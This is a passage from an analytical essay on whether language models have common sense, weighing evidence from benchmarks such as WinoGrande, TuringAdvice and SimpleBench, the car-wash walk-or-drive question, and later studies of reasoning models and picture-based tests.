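The value is zero if a word appears with a label as often as chance predicts, and positive if it appears more often. "Nobody" scored high for false statements. "Cat" did too, probably because so many of the premises described photographs of dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on questions the classifier had guessed right from the hypothesis alone, and 72.7% on those it had guessed wrong. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts, which seems right. But 72.7% is also evidence that the best model had learned something more, because a model that only copied the classifier's guesses would have scored zero on those harder questions.

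Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses, again without the premises, scored 72% on test questions written by people and 88% on those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 apparently takes the same shortcuts as the crowdworkers, and takes them more consistently.

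### Was the challenge beaten without common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues think so. Their view carries some weight because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, are criticizing a challenge they helped create. But Davis and Marcus were already prominent critics of language models.

They argue that the challenge was always a proxy for common sense. Its designers assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to because people do, but a machine may find the answer another way. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a 2011 email, predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence without bringing machines any closer to understanding. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* similarly points out that the designers of tests for people never had to consider how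 much a machine can memorize.

Their evidence comes largely from an earlier study by Yanai Elazar and others, which offered three explanations for the high scores: lenient scoring, leftover artifacts, and training data that contained the test's own knowledge or reasoning. When Elazar's team corrected for these, scores fell sharply. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for the choice. The schemas also cover few areas of life. Just one deals with what one person believes about another's beliefs, and hardly any deal with crafts or farming.

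This is a convincing case that a score of 90% doesn't prove common sense, but a weaker case that the models had none. The reasoning can become circular, because a critic can respond to every test a machine passes by deciding that the test never required common sense. To avoid this, critics have to say in advance what would count as evidence of common sense.

A reasonable standard is whether the model can use the same piece of knowledge in different tasks. Someone who knows that a large object won't fit into a small container can use that fact to understand a sentence, pack a suitcase or fit an article onto a page. Researchers can check whether a model can do the same by rewording a question or swapping the people in it. If Bob collapses and Carl comes to help, "he was very ill" refers to Bob, and if the names are swapped, the answer should change to Carl. Nearly half of the original 273 sentences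 allow such a swap. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) also favors deliberately awkward questions and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, over ordinary benchmark scores. A model's explanations deserve less weight, because people often can't explain their own snap judgments either.

The argument is also weaker for models that weren't fine-tuned. A model trained on 40,000 pronoun problems may well learn tricks that work only on such problems. GPT-3 had no such training, yet it scored 88.3%, less than two points below the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis doesn't cover models without fine-tuning.

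That leaves leakage as the main alternative explanation. The schemas had been on the web for years before GPT-3 was trained on web text, and one public collection of training text contains 58% of them. GPT-3 scored lower, at 77.7%, on WinoGrande, whose test answers are secret. Leakage may explain part of the difference, but AFLite had also been used to make WinoGrande harder. Memorization alone can't easily explain a score of 77.7% without fine-tuning. GPT-3 probably had a good deal of everyday knowledge but used it unreliably. The nonsensical answers that Marcus and Davis collected from it are as consistent with this interpretation as with their own.

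### The same questions in other words

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, ran a test of the rewording type. They took the 1,267 WinoGrande problems that researchers use for validation, removed 82 defective ones, and paraphrased the rest so that the blank came at the end. Five language models suggested the paraphrases. People chose the best ones and corrected 433 by hand. Every model did worse on the new wording:

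| Model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |

Guessing would score 50%, so OPT 66B, LLaMA 2 7B and Gemma 2 27B lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Memorization doesn't seem to be the reason. Only 22 of the problems appeared in the training text of an earlier LLaMA model, and its score on those was not significantly better, statistically. Scores fell much further on a sample of 100 of Levesque's original sentences, which had leaked widely, with LLaMA 2 70B dropping from 88% to 66%.

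Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning, but they changed both the wording and the scoring. On the original sentences, they filled the blank with each option in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the words *after* it. In the trophy example, they would compare how likely "is too large" is after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase". In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. A model may then prefer an option because it is a shorter or more common word. They acknowledge that the new measure could account for the drop, though they consider it better.

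The Gemma results are another reason for caution. Google had reported 83.7% on WinoGrande for the 27B model, far above the 66% here, and that model oddly did worse than one a third of its size. A cleaner experiment would have scored both wordings the same way. All these models are also small or old by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Choi's alternative

Choi told Hutson that a machine would have to fill a blank page to convince her that it had common sense. "You can't really hire journalists based on multiple-choice questions," she said. In TuringAdvice, her laboratory's test of this kind, a model writes advice for people who have described their problems on Reddit.

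Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *TuringAdvice*, give a mathematical reason for preferring free-form answers. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and A whatever a model has learned to notice in the question. Then

I(A; Y) ≤ H(Y)

I(A; Y) is the amount of information A gives about the answer, and H(Y) is the total needed to determine it. With two equally likely options, H(Y) is one bit, the information in a single yes or no. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for extracting more than one bit from each question, and a shallow clue may supply that bit. Useful advice can take countless forms, so a single clue won't help a model much in producing it.

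For each round, the team collected 200 popular situations that people had posted in the previous two weeks, too recently for a model to have seen them in training. Three crowdworkers compared the model's advice with the top-voted human reply, without knowing which was which, and the majority decided which was more helpful. A model whose advice was as helpful as the top-voted replies would win 50% of the time. The team did not post the model's advice on Reddit, because someone might have followed it.

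In the trial of autumn 2020, the best model was T5, trained on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice. It won 14.5% of the time, which the essay rounds to "fifteen per cent". GPT-3 won 4.0%, the same as a program that copied the top answer to the most similar old question. Crowdworkers rated 10% of GPT-3's advice as dangerous. In one question, a night-shift manager explained that the job didn't allow leaving the property and asked whether an employer could ban eating in the building. T5's reply was a question about whether there was a reason the manager couldn't leave.

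Fifteen percent sounds worse than it is, because the opponent was the best of many human replies. The second-best human reply won only 41% of the time, which is a fairer standard for an ordinary sensible person. GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage, because the posts were too long for the team to include examples in its prompt and OpenAI had not yet released it for fine-tuning. T5 was still far behind, though at the time it was above the human score on one standard set of language tests and close to it on another. The multiple-choice results had clearly hidden a large weakness.

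TuringAdvice's own weakness is that it depends on the judges. Crowdworkers can tell whether advice sounds helpful, but they are not trained to check legal advice, and nobody tried the advice out. A model could do well with replies that were confident and sympathetic but wrong.

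## Have language models acquired common sense since 2022?

In September 2026, language models overtook people on SimpleBench, a benchmark whose designers wanted to show that ordinary people still beat the best models at everyday reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions about space, time, social cues and verbal traps, each with six options. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. The standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which gives it some hint of how to answer.

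The table's scores up to November 2025 come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded the change of leader in June 2026. The September scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard published by the browser company Tabbit.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
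| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| *Human baseline* | | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

GPT-4o, a widely used model of 2024, had scored 17.8%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. Its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 10.7%, which is worse than guessing, so it must have been biased toward the wrong options.

The human baseline is much less reliable than the models' scores because it comes from nine native English speakers, who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, a range that includes the scores of both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It is therefore safer to say that the best models match people on these questions than that they beat them. But the models' improvement since 2024 is far too large for this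 uncertainty to matter. The introduction on SimpleBench's website lists Claude Fable, with 81.9%, as the top model, so its comparison with people predates the September scores.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, when people still outscored language models on SimpleBench, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants a much simpler question. The user wanted to wash a car and asked whether it was better to walk or drive to the car wash, which was 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

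In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich repeated the question for Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times. Thirty-three models, including the newer GPT-5.2, were never right.

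The wrong answers used much the same reasoning, that fifty meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. One of the right answers relied on equally poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first try because walking burns calories, which people replace with food, and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten tries, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk.

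People did worse than Wunderlich expected. Of 10,000 who answered the same question online, 71.5% chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5. Some of the rest may have clicked at random without reading, but that would explain all the errors only if 57% of the participants had done it, so many people were probably misled by the short distance too.

### Having knowledge and using it

The models that recommended walking had information about car washes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response included the caveat that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", but still recommended walking.

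Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried to find out what would make this model use what it knew. Jo put the car wash 100 meters away and asked the question 20 times under each of six conditions:

| What Jo added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| That role, plus facts about the user, such as where the car was parked | 6 |
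| The role, plus an order to write out the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the written steps | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

Telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped less than making it write down the task. In all 17 successes with the written steps alone, the model had described the task as getting *the car* to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there. Jo also followed up each wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if the user was walking. When nothing had been added to the original question, the model then corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The follow-up nearly gives the answer away, but the model could hardly have used it without knowing that a car wash needs a car.

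Like the texting driver in Hutson's essay, Sonnet 4.5 failed to apply knowledge it had. The fix, stopping to consider the purpose of the trip, is also one that people use.

However, Jo tested only one model on one question, and never asked a version in which walking was the right answer. A prompt that led the model to recommend driving for every errand would have scored just as well.

### Does the answer depend on the car?

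In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing errands that need the car with errands that don't. For instance, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. The researchers released the study in March 2026 and later added tests of models as they stood in July.

They began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine: Qwen3 in four sizes, Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They did not have these models write an answer. They read off the probability that each model gave to the two options and calculated a score in log-odds:

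s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means that the model gives walking and driving equal probability, and a positive score favors walking. Raising *e* to the power of s converts the score to odds. With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models had average scores between +2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1 for walking) and +13.8 (nearly a million to 1). Only GPT-OSS-120B favored driving, with a score of −2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1.

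Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The sensible answer for the coffee shop changes from walking to driving as the distance grows, but for the car wash it is always driving. A model that treated the car as a requirement would therefore have the same negative car-wash score at every distance. None of the seven models did. Their car-wash scores were lower than their coffee scores but fell with distance along much the same curve. The six failing models switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

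GPT-OSS-120B followed the same kind of curve. It favored walking only slightly even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away, so a small shift toward driving was enough for it to get the car wash question right.

The curves also explain what happened when Li and colleagues altered parts of the question. Removing or changing the distance moved every model toward driving. Changing the goal had smaller effects, some in the wrong direction. A short distance counts heavily in favor of walking, whatever the errand, while the errand only adds or subtracts a roughly fixed amount. The gap between the distance and goal effects depended a good deal on the replacement wording, so Li and colleagues trusted the curves more.

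They say the need for the car "nudges" the decision, which seems a little too weak. That need lowered the scores by between 2.0 and 10.1, and even a drop of 2.0 divides the odds of walking by about seven. The errand did affect the models' answers, but it didn't settle them.

### Requirements that aren't there

Developers of the leading commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of ordinary multiple-choice questions. The two versions of each differ by a few words at most. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, removes the problem that the thing is too heavy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. They then measured

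S = P(C | needed) − P(C | not needed)

where C is the more cautious action, such as taking the car. A model that always takes the car scores zero, and a model that takes it exactly when it should scores 1. Here are five of the ten models they tested, with the human raters for comparison:

| | Chose C when needed | Chose C when not needed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
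| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first, with a perfect score, on a test that asked only the first kind of question. But it chose the cautious option in 18% of the cases where there was no obstacle to the easy one. The raters' figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep, but the better models still came close to those figures.

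The models still did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where a particular object has to be at the destination. One question was whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car. On average, the models chose driving only 46% of the time. Li and colleagues tested none of the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, so the figure may well be out of date for the best systems of December 2026.

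Their results also cast some doubt on Jo's remedy. They told four models to think step by step, list the conditions for success, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably raised S, by 0.04. None of the four models was Sonnet 4.5, and two of them, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6, were already close to the human raters. Still, some of Jo's gain may have come from a general shift toward recommending driving.

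### Does thinking longer help?

Many of the newer systems are reasoning models, language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. IBM's Chris Hay argued in the company's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that failed the question were typically small or had this "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results fit that only loosely, since Kimi K2 Thinking was right in two of ten tries, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time.

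In March 2026, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested the effect of thinking on a wider range of questions, 100 in 20 categories. One is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore when the boat needs repair, and another is whether to google a solution when the internet connection is down. Of the four Claude models and four GPT models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Thinking added only about three points for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The eight models averaged 40% on questions of the car-wash type.

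Tang also reports that extended thinking lowered scores in some categories. Opus 4.6, for example, lost 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word. But each category has only five questions, so 20 points is one question. Opus 4.6 without extended thinking gained six points when Tang translated the whole test into Chinese, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. Tang also did not measure how well people do on the test. Its design is based on the assumption that any adult would find these questions trivial, and the car-wash survey is a reason to doubt that.

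*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026) makes a different case against reasoning models. It examines inferences on which formal logic and ordinary judgment disagree. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 implies "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside." Hardly anyone would accept this inference outside a logic class. Conversely, if someone tells you that you may have cake or fruit, you will conclude that you may have cake, but standard logic does not allow that inference.

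Ozeki and colleagues wrote 200 such problems, 20 for each of ten patterns, including some on which logic and everyday judgment agree. They tested four open-weight reasoning models (two GPT-OSS models, one OLMo 3.1 and one Qwen3) and three non-reasoning ones (OLMo 3.1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3). The reasoning models did very well where logic and everyday judgment agree. Where the two disagree, these models mostly followed logic, and they almost always accepted inferences like the one about the blue car. Non-reasoning models told to work step by step often came closer to everyday judgment, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning one.

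By itself this isn't much of a failing. The prompt asked whether one statement "follows from" another, which sounds like a question from a logic exam. It is more telling that the models could not easily change their approach. Ozeki and colleagues measured

FB = share of answers that match logic − share that match everyday judgment

on the patterns where the two conflict, so that +1 is pure logic and −1 is pure everyday judgment. When they asked for strict logic, nearly all the models came close to +1. When they asked for what people would naturally infer, no model got below about −0.65, and the two GPT-OSS models stayed near zero.

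Researchers with training in logic decided what counted as everyday judgment and did not check their labels with a large sample of ordinary people. They also point out that the problems need no knowledge of the world, so this is not a test of common sense in general. But the results suggest that training on mathematics and science can leave a model with habits that suit those subjects better than conversation.

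### Easy questions about pictures

In November 2026 Claude helped prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The same month, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of things that nearly everybody can do. It has 544 prompts, some with pictures, in families of four similar questions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

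The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires consistent success across a whole family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score, and the best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

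Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Those mistakes still matter to anyone who relies on a model all day. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and miscounting mugs is more a failure to see what is in the picture than a lack of common sense.

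Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes examples closer to physical common sense. In one, two teams of horses are pulling plows across a field, and the question is whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, so they must be. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered, on three tries each, that the chains hung slack. They also missed that two more books would fit into the gaps on a library shelf. Elorian, which builds AI models itself, chose these examples because the models failed them, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. But all three models made the same mistakes on every try, so the failures weren't bad luck.

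### Patching and learning

Choi had described the mixture of brilliance and foolishness in 2024 in *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast interview. She called the capabilities of language models "phenomenal" and beyond what scientists had expected. But when asked how long 30 pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, ChatGPT answered 30 hours, though clothes on a line dry at the same time. The example became popular, and ChatGPT soon got it right. It failed again when Choi rearranged the sentences, then got that version right a month or two later. When she asked about a shirt that takes three hours and a pair of pants that takes five, it again did unnecessary arithmetic.

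Choi argued that people don't need to learn this case by case. Once they know how clothes dry, they can answer all three versions.

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, is less impressed by these puzzles. She said that the car-wash question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit, and that anyone who tries to get a wrong answer can get one from a person too. Her first point partly supports Choi, since a model may have learned the answer about the car wash without learning that a car must also be present to get new tires. Li and colleagues asked about the tires several months after the car-wash question spread online, and the models still chose walking more often than not. The survey of 10,000 people supports Danilevsky's point about human error.

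On the other hand, SimpleBench's questions are so varied that developers could hardly have raised the best score from 42% to 87% by correcting one famous puzzle at a time. The better models also came close to the human raters on Li's pairs, where a memorized preference for driving would have hurt their scores as much as it helped. Something more general has improved, although the models still get some errands wrong.

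People still learn from a single mistake more reliably than language models do. Somebody who walks to the car wash will feel foolish and is unlikely to walk to the tire shop. As Danilevsky explained, correcting a model in conversation has no lasting effect. Its developers have to retrain it, and one correction then competes with millions of other pieces of text.
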